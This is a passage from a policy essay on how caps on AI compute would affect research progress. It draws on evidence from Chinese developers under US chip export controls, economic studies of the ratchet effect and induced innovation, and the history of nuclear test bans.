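A single elasticity for all AI research doesn't capture the large differences between kinds of work. Davidson suggests that developers would turn to whichever route needed the least compute. AI systems could pursue some of these routes with hardly any experiments.

Making code faster is the clearest case, because a developer can time a program before and after a change and check that the results match without training a large model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning. Each was randomly given one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

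Faster code would weaken a cap on chips more than a cap on FLOP. If a program does the same arithmetic in half the time, a developer with a fixed number of chips can train with twice as many operations. Under a FLOP cap, the same program brings no benefit unless it also removes some of the arithmetic. In the NanoGPT speedrun, faster software accounted for only a small part of the gain.

A mathematical proof needs even less compute to check. AI systems could use proofs to rule out designs that can't work, or to show that a cheaper calculation gives the same answer as an expensive one. But proofs rarely show which of two training methods will produce the more capable language model. For example, researchers couldn't tell from theory whether mixture-of-experts models would keep their advantage as they grew, so they had to train larger ones. An algorithm that takes fewer steps on paper may also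 run no faster on real chips at the sizes used in training, so a developer would have to measure how much chip time it saves.

Agents could also improve the software around a finished model, such as the tools it can use and the way it divides up a long task. These changes can make the model more capable without any training, so they would not count toward a limit on training compute. Developers would still need to run the model many times to test them.

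In other work, labour can replace much less of the compute. Researchers have to train models at several sizes to learn whether a method's advantage lasts as models grow, and some problems, such as the unstable attention scores that Moonshot encountered, may not appear in small models. Reinforcement learning takes many attempts at each task, and every attempt uses compute. AI researchers could choose these experiments better and abandon failures earlier, but they would still have to run some of them.

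Automation could thus speed up AI research unevenly. AI systems are improving fastest at tasks whose answers software can check, and much of the research that needs few experiments is of that kind. Under a strict cap, such work might speed up a great deal, while tests of new training methods might become the slowest part of research.

### Limits on research compute and on new models

In the AI Futures Project's November 2026 proposal, Larsen and Dean would limit capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute. The limit would cover both the chips that run experiments and the chips that run AI systems for that research, so a company could not get around it by replacing experiments with more agents.

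The earlier calculation of a 1.9-fold slowdown, for an example company that starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research, assumes that the cut affects only experiments. If AI systems did all the research and lost the same share of their compute, the slowdown could approach fourfold. For a company that still relied on human researchers, the slowdown would be somewhere between these two figures.

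Companies would log every job on their chips, classify it, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. The broad definition of capabilities research includes generating or filtering data, and any work that advances both capabilities and safety. Larsen and Dean would also have companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the restricted category. They worry most about research on chips missing from the company's records and about capabilities work labeled as something else. With additional checks, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat.

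Larsen and Dean call their estimate of a one-year delay rough. Because the limit is a share of a company's total compute, the permitted amount would grow as the total grew. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, research compute has grown about 3.7-fold a year. If a company's total compute grew that fast, 15% of it would equal 64% of the original total after about 13 months. A limit set as a fixed amount of compute would not loosen in this way.

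Governments could instead impose a deployment lag, a required wait between finishing a new model and using it for AI research. Larsen and Dean treat this as a separate policy that the same records could help verify, since companies would log which model did each piece of internal work. A lag would temporarily keep a company from using its newest model for research, but the company could still run as many experiments, and as many copies of its older models, as its chips allow. Under the 15% limit, it could use its newest model for research at once, but would have far fewer chips for running the model and its experiments.

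The METR trial allows a rough estimate of how much a lag might slow progress. If a new model made all research labour 1.8 times as fast as the old one did, doing without it would slow progress in methods by a factor of about 1.4 (1.8^0.55). That is less than the 1.9-fold slowdown from the 15% limit, and it would end when the wait was over. However, one coding task is a poor guide to research as a whole. The effect of a lag would also grow if AI progress sped up, because a three-month wait would take up a quarter of the time between models released a year apart, but three-quarters of the time between models released four months apart.

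## What Chinese developers achieved under chip export controls

American export controls are the closest anyone has come to limiting the compute of highly capable researchers. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, yet Chinese companies have kept building models that are only months behind the best American models. This seems to be evidence that efficiency research needs little compute, although the controls differed from a worldwide cap in several important ways.

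### What the controls restricted

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security first issued rules that kept Nvidia's best chips, including the H100, out of China. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers by giving the H100 slower connections to neighbouring chips. A year later the bureau extended the controls to more products, including the H800, and to more countries, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Since November 2023 sellers have also needed a licence to supply foreign branches of Chinese companies, a rule the bureau had to restate in May 2026, according to Quartz (2026). The bureau has sometimes loosened the controls too. In January 2026 it began to review licence applications for chips such as the H200, an H100 with more memory, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

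Chinese companies could meanwhile rent chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, or a linked group of them, that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. Data centres already above this threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

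The threshold still allows a lot of research. If each H100 performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, nearly three times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3.

### DeepSeek's methods

DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the total training time at 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. These figures exclude earlier research and experiments. Meta had used about eight times as many chips for its largest Llama 3 model, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

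Much of the saving came from a mixture-of-experts design that uses 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters for each token. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that training took 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense model, which V3 outperformed. But the basic design was already seven years old and Meta had chosen not to use it, so the tenfold difference is a poor measure of what DeepSeek invented.

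DeepSeek's own contributions to the design were narrower. It divided the network into many small experts and found a better way to spread work evenly among them. If a model sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert an adjustable bias, which it lowers after each training step if the expert is overloaded and raises if it is underused.

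V3 also did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers rather than the usual 16-bit ones, which halved the memory each number needed and made the calculations faster. Rounding errors can build up at this lower precision. To limit this, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small blocks, regularly transferred running totals to a more precise format, and kept higher precision for sensitive parts such as attention. Others had proposed 8-bit training, but DeepSeek was the first to show it worked in a model of this size.

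The H800's slow connections probably influenced the design as well. DeepSeek scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while they were calculating. It also saved enough memory to avoid splitting individual layers among several chips, which works badly when connections are slow. Like 8-bit arithmetic, these techniques save chip time without reducing the number of operations. All of these methods would help a developer under a hardware cap but not one under a FLOP cap, unless the rules gave 8-bit operations less weight.

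Another of DeepSeek's best-known methods, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory needed to run a model. While a model writes, it stores a record of every earlier token. DeepSeek compressed this record to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's model. For a text of 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek's record takes up 7 gigabytes, while Meta's takes up 52, most of an H100's memory.

DeepSeek's later work also focused on long texts. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small component quickly scores all the earlier tokens, and the full attention calculation uses only the highest-scoring ones. DeepSeek added this to an existing model through further training, so it could test the idea without training a new model from scratch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design that compresses the stored tokens first. With a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the operations per token and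 10% of the memory that V3.2 needed.

The export controls left DeepSeek with less compute than its American rivals, but the compute it used for training still grew. DeepSeek trained the larger V4 model, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. That took about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as V3.

### Moonshot's yearly gain

The best figure for the pace of improvement under the controls comes from Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a year after K2. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports an improvement of about 2.5 times in "overall scaling efficiency" over K2, close to Ho and colleagues' historical estimate of 2.7 times a year.

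Moonshot attributes the gain to two new components, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, as well as to a sparser mixture-of-experts design that uses 16 of 896 experts at a time and to better data and training methods. In many layers, Kimi Delta Attention replaces the growing record of earlier tokens with a memory of fixed size. Moonshot had introduced it nine months earlier (Zhang et al., 2025). Attention Residuals lets each layer draw more on some earlier layers than others, instead of adding them all together equally.

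*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026), which proposes a competing method, checks part of this. In its tests at four model sizes, a standard design needed 1.35 times as much compute as Attention Residuals to reach the same loss. The gain was 1.30 for a DeepSeek method used in V4 for the same purpose, and 1.58 for the paper's own method. If the 1.35 gain held in a model as large as K3, Moonshot's other changes would together account for a factor of about 1.9.

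The 2.5-fold figure comes from one company's comparison of two of its own models. K3 has about three times as many active parameters as K2, so some of the gain may depend on the larger scale. But the figure is evidence against the idea that Chinese efficiency research slowed drastically.

### Signs that scarcity hurt

Chinese developers say they are behind. DeepSeek estimates that V4 trails the leading models by three to six months in reasoning. Moonshot reports that K3 is weaker overall than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and acknowledges "a noticeable gap in user experience" in its announcement, Kimi (2026). *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026) puts open models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, roughly six months behind and reports that the gap has started to widen again. It also raises the possibility that sparse attention is partly responsible,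 because a model that skips most of the earlier text may miss something it needs. If so, some of the measured savings came with a loss of ability.

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI, which doubts that better methods can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and might therefore do research 1.9 times as fast. That implies that research speed grows with compute raised to a power of about 0.5, similar to Greenblatt's guess of 0.45. This exponent is an assumption about how research works, not a measurement of what either country's researchers produced.

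Serving customers also uses scarce chips. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers after K3's launch because it lacked compute, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

The November 2026 rule may make the shortage much worse. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The company recently cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

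The interval could double without Moonshot's research slowing by half, because the same training run takes twice as long on half the chips. If slower research alone caused the doubling, Greenblatt's exponent would imply that Moonshot expected to lose almost 80% of its experiment compute. Moonshot has not published how much of its compute is overseas or how it divides that compute between experiments and training.

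Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, shows both effects of scarcity. It has delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule could push the release into 2027. In the meantime it has released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, by the company's account, matches models three or four times larger. A smaller model can still take a lot of compute to train, so the comparison doesn't show how much training compute the new design saves.

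### Why the controls were not a cap

The controls did not fully cut off Chinese developers' access to advanced chips. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, probably for training. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Chinese companies also obtained a good deal of compute legally, by buying H800s before the 2023 rules and renting chips abroad. Nobody outside these companies knows how much compute they had, so outsiders can't tell how much of a shortage their methods overcame.

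Chinese researchers also built on foreign work. A paper by researchers at Meta inspired V3's training objective, in which the model predicts several tokens ahead. Kimi Delta Attention extends Gated DeltaNet, a design from researchers at MIT and Nvidia, and V4 uses the Muon optimiser. Some of these ideas, including Muon, took so little compute to develop that researchers would still have found them under a cap. Losing discoveries like reasoning models, which OpenAI demonstrated first, would be more serious. Chinese companies also used each other's methods. *Kimi K2* describes a version of attention similar to the one in DeepSeek-V3.

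Distillation may have helped Chinese developers even more. In September 2026, Anthropic reported intercepting nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using an Anthropic model's outputs to build K3. Useful skills can be transferred with little text. Epoch AI points out that about 4 billion tokens from DeepSeek-R1 were enough to improve smaller models substantially, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold.

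DeepSeek's researchers reportedly expect their lag behind the best American models, now three to six months, to grow to nine months if they lose access to distillation. To compare this with Epoch AI's guess, suppose that leading developers' training compute grows fivefold a year and their methods improve threefold, so that their effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The additional lag of three to six months then corresponds to a factor of about 2 to 4 in effective compute. This agrees reasonably well with Epoch AI's guess, although both estimates are rough.

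Comparisons of designs trained from scratch on the same text are better evidence of what Chinese researchers invented than the capability gap is. Distillation can make a Chinese model's test scores look closer to the frontier than its developer's own methods would have brought it, but it can't explain why Attention Residuals beat a standard design in such a comparison.

American companies also kept training larger models during this period, which gave Chinese developers stronger models to learn from each year. This may be how Chinese developers stayed roughly the same distance behind despite slower research of their own. A worldwide cap would cut off the supply of stronger models, so it could slow progress more than the Chinese record suggests.

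The published record probably also exaggerates the benefits of scarcity, because the leading American companies may have made similar discoveries and kept them secret.

### How to isolate the effect of scarcity

A fair comparison would need two groups of equally skilled researchers who could read the same papers and use the same models, but had different amounts of compute. Outsiders would then use each group's new methods to train models from scratch, on the same text and at several sizes, and measure the compute-equivalent gains over existing work. The difference between the groups' yearly gains would show how much scarcity slowed or encouraged invention.

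The November 2026 rule may make an approximate version possible. It should hurt companies that rented chips abroad more than those that relied on chips inside China. Researchers could measure how much each group's yearly gain changed after the rule, much as Furman, Murray and Stern did for stem cell research. Both groups would face the same restrictions on distillation and have access to the same foreign papers, so those influences should largely cancel out if the groups had relied on them to a similar degree. Comparing China with the United States would lack this advantage, because American companies face no restrictions on distillation from their own models and publish too little for outsiders to test their methods.

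Only a handful of companies are suitable to study, and they would have to disclose how much compute they lost. Their researchers would also still be learning from frontier developers that kept scaling up. Estimating the effect of a worldwide cap would require tracing each new method back through the work it built on and excluding any method that depended on experiments larger than the cap would allow.

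## Who would pay for efficiency research under a cap

Chinese developers under export controls could still sell a better model anywhere in the world, so a discovery that saved compute still earned them money. A worldwide cap could change that, because it would stop every company from selling models much more capable than the cap allows, leaving less to earn from research. But it would also make compute scarcer, and companies that couldn't buy more would have good reason to use what they had efficiently.

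A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang*, a LessWrong post about limits on training runs, expects scarcity to push developers toward efficient methods they have neglected. *Cruxes for overhang* itself questions why laboratories would look for better algorithms only when they couldn't scale up. Companies already profit from both scaling and better algorithms, so a cap's effect on efficiency research depends on whether it would make efficiency worth more or less to them.

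### A company deciding whether to fund a project

Suppose a company can spend $80 million on a project that will halve the operations its model needs for each token. This would double training efficiency and halve the cost of running the finished model. The company sells $2 billion of AI services a year and pays $400 million to run them. Customers would pay 20% more for a model trained with twice the effective compute. Rivals will copy the method after a year, so the company counts only one year's benefit. Suppose also that a cap would halve its sales and its running costs.

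| | Gain from a better model | Saving on running it | Profit after the $80m cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $400m | $200m | $520m |
| Fixed cap | $200m | $100m | $220m |
| Cap halved when the project succeeds | $0 | $100m | $20m |

In the last case, the company's method is twice as efficient, but regulators allow it only half as many operations, so the resulting model is only as capable as the old one. The new model still costs half as much to run, and that saving alone pays for the project.

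An optimiser such as Muon speeds up training without making the finished model cheaper to run. If an optimiser cost $80 million to develop and doubled training efficiency, it would bring in $400 million without a cap, $200 million under a fixed cap and nothing under a cap that was lowered in response to the gain. A falling cap would therefore steer companies toward research on running costs. Training efficiency would still improve, because some methods, such as mixture-of-experts designs, reduce the computation per token both in training and in use.

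Under most caps, savings on the training bill itself would be too small to matter. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, so a company that doubled its efficiency and used half the compute would save about $7 million.

### The ratchet effect

Economists have studied this problem in planned economies. A factory that beat its production target could expect a higher target the next year, so its managers had a reason to hold back. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models the manager's choice as a trade-off between a larger reward now and more demanding targets later. AI developers under a compute cap would face a similar trade-off if regulators lowered the cap in response to more capable models.

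Environmental regulators face a similar ratchet effect when they tighten pollution standards after each improvement in technology. It works against them because they usually want companies to invent cleaner methods. The same effect would help regulators who wanted to slow AI efficiency research, so some standard advice would be reversed. In a theoretical model, Heyes (1995), in *Lagged Regulation of Energy Industries*, found that a longer delay before standards tighten encourages the regulated company to do research, because it benefits from its lower costs for longer. In the example above, a company would earn the full $200 million from a better model if regulators took a year to respond. A treaty intended to discourage research should therefore lower the cap quickly after each improvement.

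Heyes also found that longer delays discourage outside inventors, because they can charge more for a technology once the standard is strict. So if regulators responded quickly, developers would do less research themselves, but a specialist firm could sell efficient methods at a high price to developers struggling with the new cap.

A cap that fell on a schedule fixed in advance would not create a ratchet effect. If the cap were going to halve next year regardless of what anyone discovered, a company would keep the full benefit of its own discoveries and would need them just to maintain its current model. A schedule is easier to negotiate than repeated reviews, but it would preserve much more of the incentive to do research.

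A company may still gain from efficiency research if a tighter cap hurts its rivals more. If one company doubles its efficiency in secret and regulators halve the cap for everyone, that company keeps its old level of capability while its rivals fall behind, and it could take their customers. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, calls this raising rivals' costs and shows that it can offset the ratchet effect in industries with a few large firms. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. DuPont, a leader in substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, planned to stop making those chemicals ahead of schedule, and some analysts thought it hoped to speed up regulation that would hurt its competitors. By contrast, analysts have accused American carmakers of delaying emission standards in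 the 1970s by deliberately slowing their research.

AI has a few large developers too, so a company might even want to tell regulators that it had become more efficient, as long as it didn't have to explain how. This tactic would fail if the treaty required companies to publish their methods.

Evidence on whether people hold back is mixed. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, ran experiments in which employers could raise output requirements after seeing how much a worker produced. Workers restricted their output substantially when the labour market had no competition, but competition almost eliminated this restriction. An international cap resembles the version without competition in one respect, because developers couldn't leave for a more lenient regulator.

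The effect may not appear among senior managers, even without any such escape. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2024) used nine annual surveys of managers and executives. Their targets rose after a good year, but they considered the new targets easier to meet than the old ones. The firms had apparently raised the targets by less than performance had improved. Regulators might similarly lower a cap by less than efficiency had improved, because they can't measure efficiency precisely. In the example, a cap that fell enough to cancel only half of the doubling, measured on a logarithmic scale, would leave the company about $95 million from its better model.

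### When spending on compute cannot rise

Epoch AI argues that efficiency gains usually increase demand for chips, although many people expected DeepSeek's efficient models to reduce it. Spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold while methods improved rapidly, and Epoch AI gives two reasons. Better methods make large training runs more worthwhile, because the same compute produces a better model. They also make AI services cheaper, so customers use AI in place of other things they pay for, including human work.

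A per-run cap would block the first of these responses but leave the second mostly intact, since companies could still run as many copies of permitted models as customers wanted. A hardware cap would restrict both.

The same argument has a consequence for research under a cap. Let V(x) be the yearly value of a model trained with effective compute x. A 1% gain in efficiency raises x by 1%, so its value is proportional to

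x × V′(x)

where V′(x) is the value of one more unit of effective compute. A company that can buy as much compute as it likes keeps buying until the last unit is worth no more than it costs. Its total spending on training compute then also equals x × V′(x). If efficiency gains lead companies to spend more, this quantity must increase with x. A cap holds x down, so it makes each efficiency gain worth less.

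If Epoch AI is right about spending, a cap would reduce the commercial return on efficiency research. The reverse would hold if customers wanted a certain level of capability and little more. Efficiency gains would then reduce spending, and a cap too low to reach that level would make the research more valuable. Epoch AI acknowledges that computing in general followed this pattern. American spending on computers rose to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then declined relative to the economy even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI expects AI to be different because it could replace human labour across many industries.

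This simple model leaves out rivalry, which could raise the return. Normally a company with more money can train on more chips than its competitors. Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that falling training costs help such companies keep their lead, while also letting more groups reproduce existing models. Under a per-run cap, all large developers would have the same maximum. Better methods and data would then be the main ways to outdo a competitor, and a company might spend heavily on them even if the industry as a whole gained little.

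The number of chips also affects how much a software improvement is worth. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, a better chip design improves only chips made afterward, while better software improves every chip already in use. A hardware cap that kept the world's stock of chips small would therefore reduce the value of each software improvement, whereas a per-run cap would let the stock keep growing.

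Tradable compute permits would give companies the most direct reason to pay for efficiency research, because a company that needed less compute could sell its spare allowance. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes such a market and calculates that a rational company would use fewer FLOP under it, possibly with higher profits. But the buyer would use the spare allowance, so total compute would stay the same while methods improved. The newsletter writer felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, instead recommends a hard cap on the compute that companies use for research, with a progressive tax below it, which would make the research itself more expensive.

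### How inventors respond to scarcity

Energy is the best-studied case of scarcity encouraging invention. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to estimate how inventors responded to energy prices. He measured each technology's share of all domestic patent applications, to exclude changes in patenting overall, and accounted for how useful existing knowledge was to new inventors. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, reports that across 11 technologies a 10% rise in energy prices eventually led to about 3.5% more patenting, with more than half of the effect coming within five years. Solar energy patents rose from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975.

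Ley, Stucki and Woerter found almost the same response in 18 industrialised countries over 30 years. Green inventions rose 3.4% after a 10% increase in energy prices.

If a cap made compute ten times as valuable to developers and AI researchers responded like these inventors, research effort would grow about 2.3-fold (10^0.354). With an exponent of 0.55 for labour, that would make progress at most 1.6 times as fast, which would only partly offset the 2.8-fold slowdown from a tenfold cut in experiment compute. The inventors' response to energy prices also faded, with patenting in most of the technologies peaking in the late 1970s, before prices did. Popp attributes this to inventors using up the easier ideas.

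Expensive energy is only a loose parallel to a compute cap. Buyers could still get more energy by paying for it, and no regulator reduced the amount they could buy when they insulated their houses. The comparison fits a hardware cap best, because such a cap would make all computing scarce. Under a per-run cap, chips might get cheaper, since developers would no longer need huge clusters for a single model.

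Popp studied scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from power station smoke. The findings are closer to the third case in the example, in which regulators cancel every gain in capability and research moves to another kind of improvement. Before 1990, most new American coal plants had to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide. Companies gained nothing by removing more, so inventors made scrubbers cheaper to operate but not more effective. In 1990 Congress introduced tradable permits, which rewarded further reductions. Inventors then filed fewer scrubber patents, but each year's new knowledge raised the share of pollution removed by 1.71%.

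The European Union's carbon market is closer in legal form to a compute cap, because it limits a total quantity. Its rules cover some industrial installations and exclude others, and *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) used this difference to compare firms. It found that the market increased low-carbon patenting by as much as 10% among regulated firms, without reducing their other patenting. The market had no detectable effect on firms outside the system, so the increase for Europe as a whole was just under 1%.

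These effects are small, but the cap was loose in its early years, and permit prices fell close to zero in 2007. A compute cap tight enough to matter would put far more pressure on developers. It would also cover the companies that do most research on large models, whereas, judging by the European figures, regulated firms produced only about a tenth of low-carbon patents. However, a compute cap could stop researchers from testing an idea, a problem that engineers testing cleaner machines rarely face under carbon limits.

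### How inventors respond to a smaller market

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used changes in the age of the American population to study how drug companies respond when the potential reward changes. Simply comparing sales with inventions would have been misleading, because good drugs create their own markets. They instead worked out which age groups used each category of drug, then calculated how each potential market would have grown or shrunk from changes in population and income alone. As the large generation born after the Second World War reached middle age, companies introduced more drugs for middle-aged people and fewer for the young.

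Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1% increase in the potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. Actual sales also rose by about 4%, so they considered the result consistent with innovation rising in proportion to actual market size. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015), which used newer data and methods, found a much weaker response, about 0.23% more innovation for each 1% increase in the expected market.

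If a cap halved the market for AI models, research would fall by 50% on the higher estimate and 15% on the lower one. If the same cap doubled the value of compute, Popp's estimate implies that scarcity would increase research by 28%. Together, these effects would leave total research between 36% lower and 9% higher. This calculation applies results from other industries to a much more sudden change, so it can't predict what AI companies would do. It does show that incentives alone could raise or lower research.

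Just as drug companies could move researchers to a disease with a growing market, AI companies could move people from training methods to making models cheaper to run, robotics or specialised products. A cap might therefore reduce research on training efficiency by more than it reduced total research spending. Acemoglu and Linn found that drug companies respond to expected changes in demand 10 to 20 years ahead. AI projects are much shorter, but investors could still cut funding while governments were negotiating a treaty, before any cap applied.

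### Investors and public money

The leading AI companies differ in how they depend on sales. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid for much of their growth with money from investors, who expect future models to earn far more than current ones. Google can fund its AI laboratory with advertising profits. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer founded DeepSeek and financed its early research.

A cap would probably do the most harm to companies that rely on investors. Epoch AI writes that compute can keep growing at its historical rate until at least 2030 if investors pay for it, which depends on commercial success. It puts spending on all computing hardware at about 0.6% of American GDP, compared with about 60% for labour, so AI that could do most human work might justify a hundredfold increase. A cap that ruled out such AI would remove that prospect, even if chatbots and coding tools stayed profitable.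 Companies that lost funding could then run fewer experiments, even where the rules allowed them. But a per-run cap would also free some money, because companies would no longer have to pay for ever larger training runs.

Other funders don't need to sell a product. Universities reward researchers for publications, and a lower cap wouldn't make a discovery less publishable. The volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun compete for a record. Neither group would lose income if regulators lowered the cap to cancel out a gain in capability.

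Such funders could afford some of this research. At $2 per H100-hour, the compute for the most expensive innovation in Barnett's catalogue would cost about $550,000, and the compute for Moonshot's tests of Muon in larger models about $140,000. Failed attempts and salaries could make the total several times higher, and a hardware cap would raise the price of chips. Even so, a government research agency could pay for many such projects. A university would have more trouble getting large clusters and engineers who can run them than getting the money.

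States have the strongest reasons to keep funding efficiency research without commercial demand. A military might want the most capable system the cap allows, whatever it costs, and a government planning to cheat would value methods that work on a small hidden cluster. Public funders might also pay to keep skilled researchers available in case the agreement collapsed, as the United States kept paying its nuclear weapons designers after it stopped testing.

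## What nuclear test bans did to weapons design

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since September 1992, but its laboratories have continued to study and modify warheads. Test bans are a useful comparison for a compute cap because governments gave up the largest experiments but kept the smaller ones and computer modelling, so we can see how much researchers could still do.

### Limits on testing since 1963

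In 1963 a treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) reports that the nuclear powers continued testing underground to develop new weapons. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts that the agreement then stalled in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating.

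The American moratorium followed in 1992. A month after the country's last test, President George H. W. Bush signed a law that strictly limited further tests, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). Four years later the United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size. It has 188 signatures, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports 179 ratifications. The treaty is not in force because nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested them between 2006 and 2017.

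The moratorium has come under strain. In autumn 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the department doesn't test warheads and that it was unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. In 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear test in June 2020. The evidence from monitoring stations is inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

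As of October 2026, Trump had threatened to resume explosive nuclear testing but had not done so. Atwood and Winkie (2026) report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that American and Chinese officials were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, had just set off a conventional explosion underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

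### What tests provided and what replaced them

A nuclear test could show whether a design worked and let designers correct their computer models. Simulation was the main way of designing weapons even before the moratorium, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical review for the American government. But the programs relied on approximations, so designers adjusted them to match past test results.

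The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed dozens of current and retired weapons scientists for a 1995 study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). Designers told them that a prediction of an explosion's power was "pretty good" if the measured power came within 25% of it. Scientists used between 10% and 30% of American tests to check their understanding of the physics rather than to try out a weapon design.

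After 1992 the United States replaced nuclear tests with a programme called stockpile stewardship. Scientists take warheads out of storage and inspect them, compare new calculations with records of old tests, and carry out experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. One facility at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory takes X-ray images of mock-ups. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore, the second American design laboratory, uses lasers to study materials under conditions similar to those in a nuclear explosion.

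The computing power available to weapons designers grew most of all, rising about 100,000-fold between the mid-1990s and the 2012 report, or roughly doubling every year.

Stewardship worked better than experts had expected, and scientists became more confident about modifying warheads between 2002 and 2012 even though the United States conducted no tests. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the United States could maintain its weapons without tests, but considered changes to their nuclear parts risky and advised against them. In 2012 the National Research Council judged that some such changes could be credible and feasible, as long as they stayed within the range of designs that the United States had already tested. It warned that some of the proposed safety and security improvements would need more scientific understanding than anyone had.

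### New warheads before and after 1992

A former Los Alamos official quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus said that the United States regularly designed, tested and manufactured new weapons for about 50 years. This continued after the 1974 limit. The W87 and W88 missile warheads, for example, both entered service in the 1980s. New designs stopped after 1992, and all seven main types in the American arsenal in 2012 dated from before the moratorium.

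The moratorium doesn't fully explain this, because demand collapsed at the same time. A Department of Defense handbook says the United States stopped both producing new weapons and conducting explosive tests after the Cold War. Its stockpile shrank by 75% between 1989 and 2009. Designers might have produced few new warheads in those years even if they had been allowed to test them.

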